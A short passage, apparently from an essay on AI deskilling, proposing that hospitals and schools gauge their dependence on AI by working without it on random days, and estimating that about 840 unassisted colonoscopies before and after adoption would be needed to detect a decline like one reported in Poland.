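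Hospitals and schools could also measure their dependence on AI directly by working without it on randomly chosen days. To have a good chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 840 unassisted colonoscopies before it adopted AI and another 840 afterwards. Large hospitals could manage that, and small ones could pool their results. A hospital that waited until AI was routine would have no record of how well its doctors did before.
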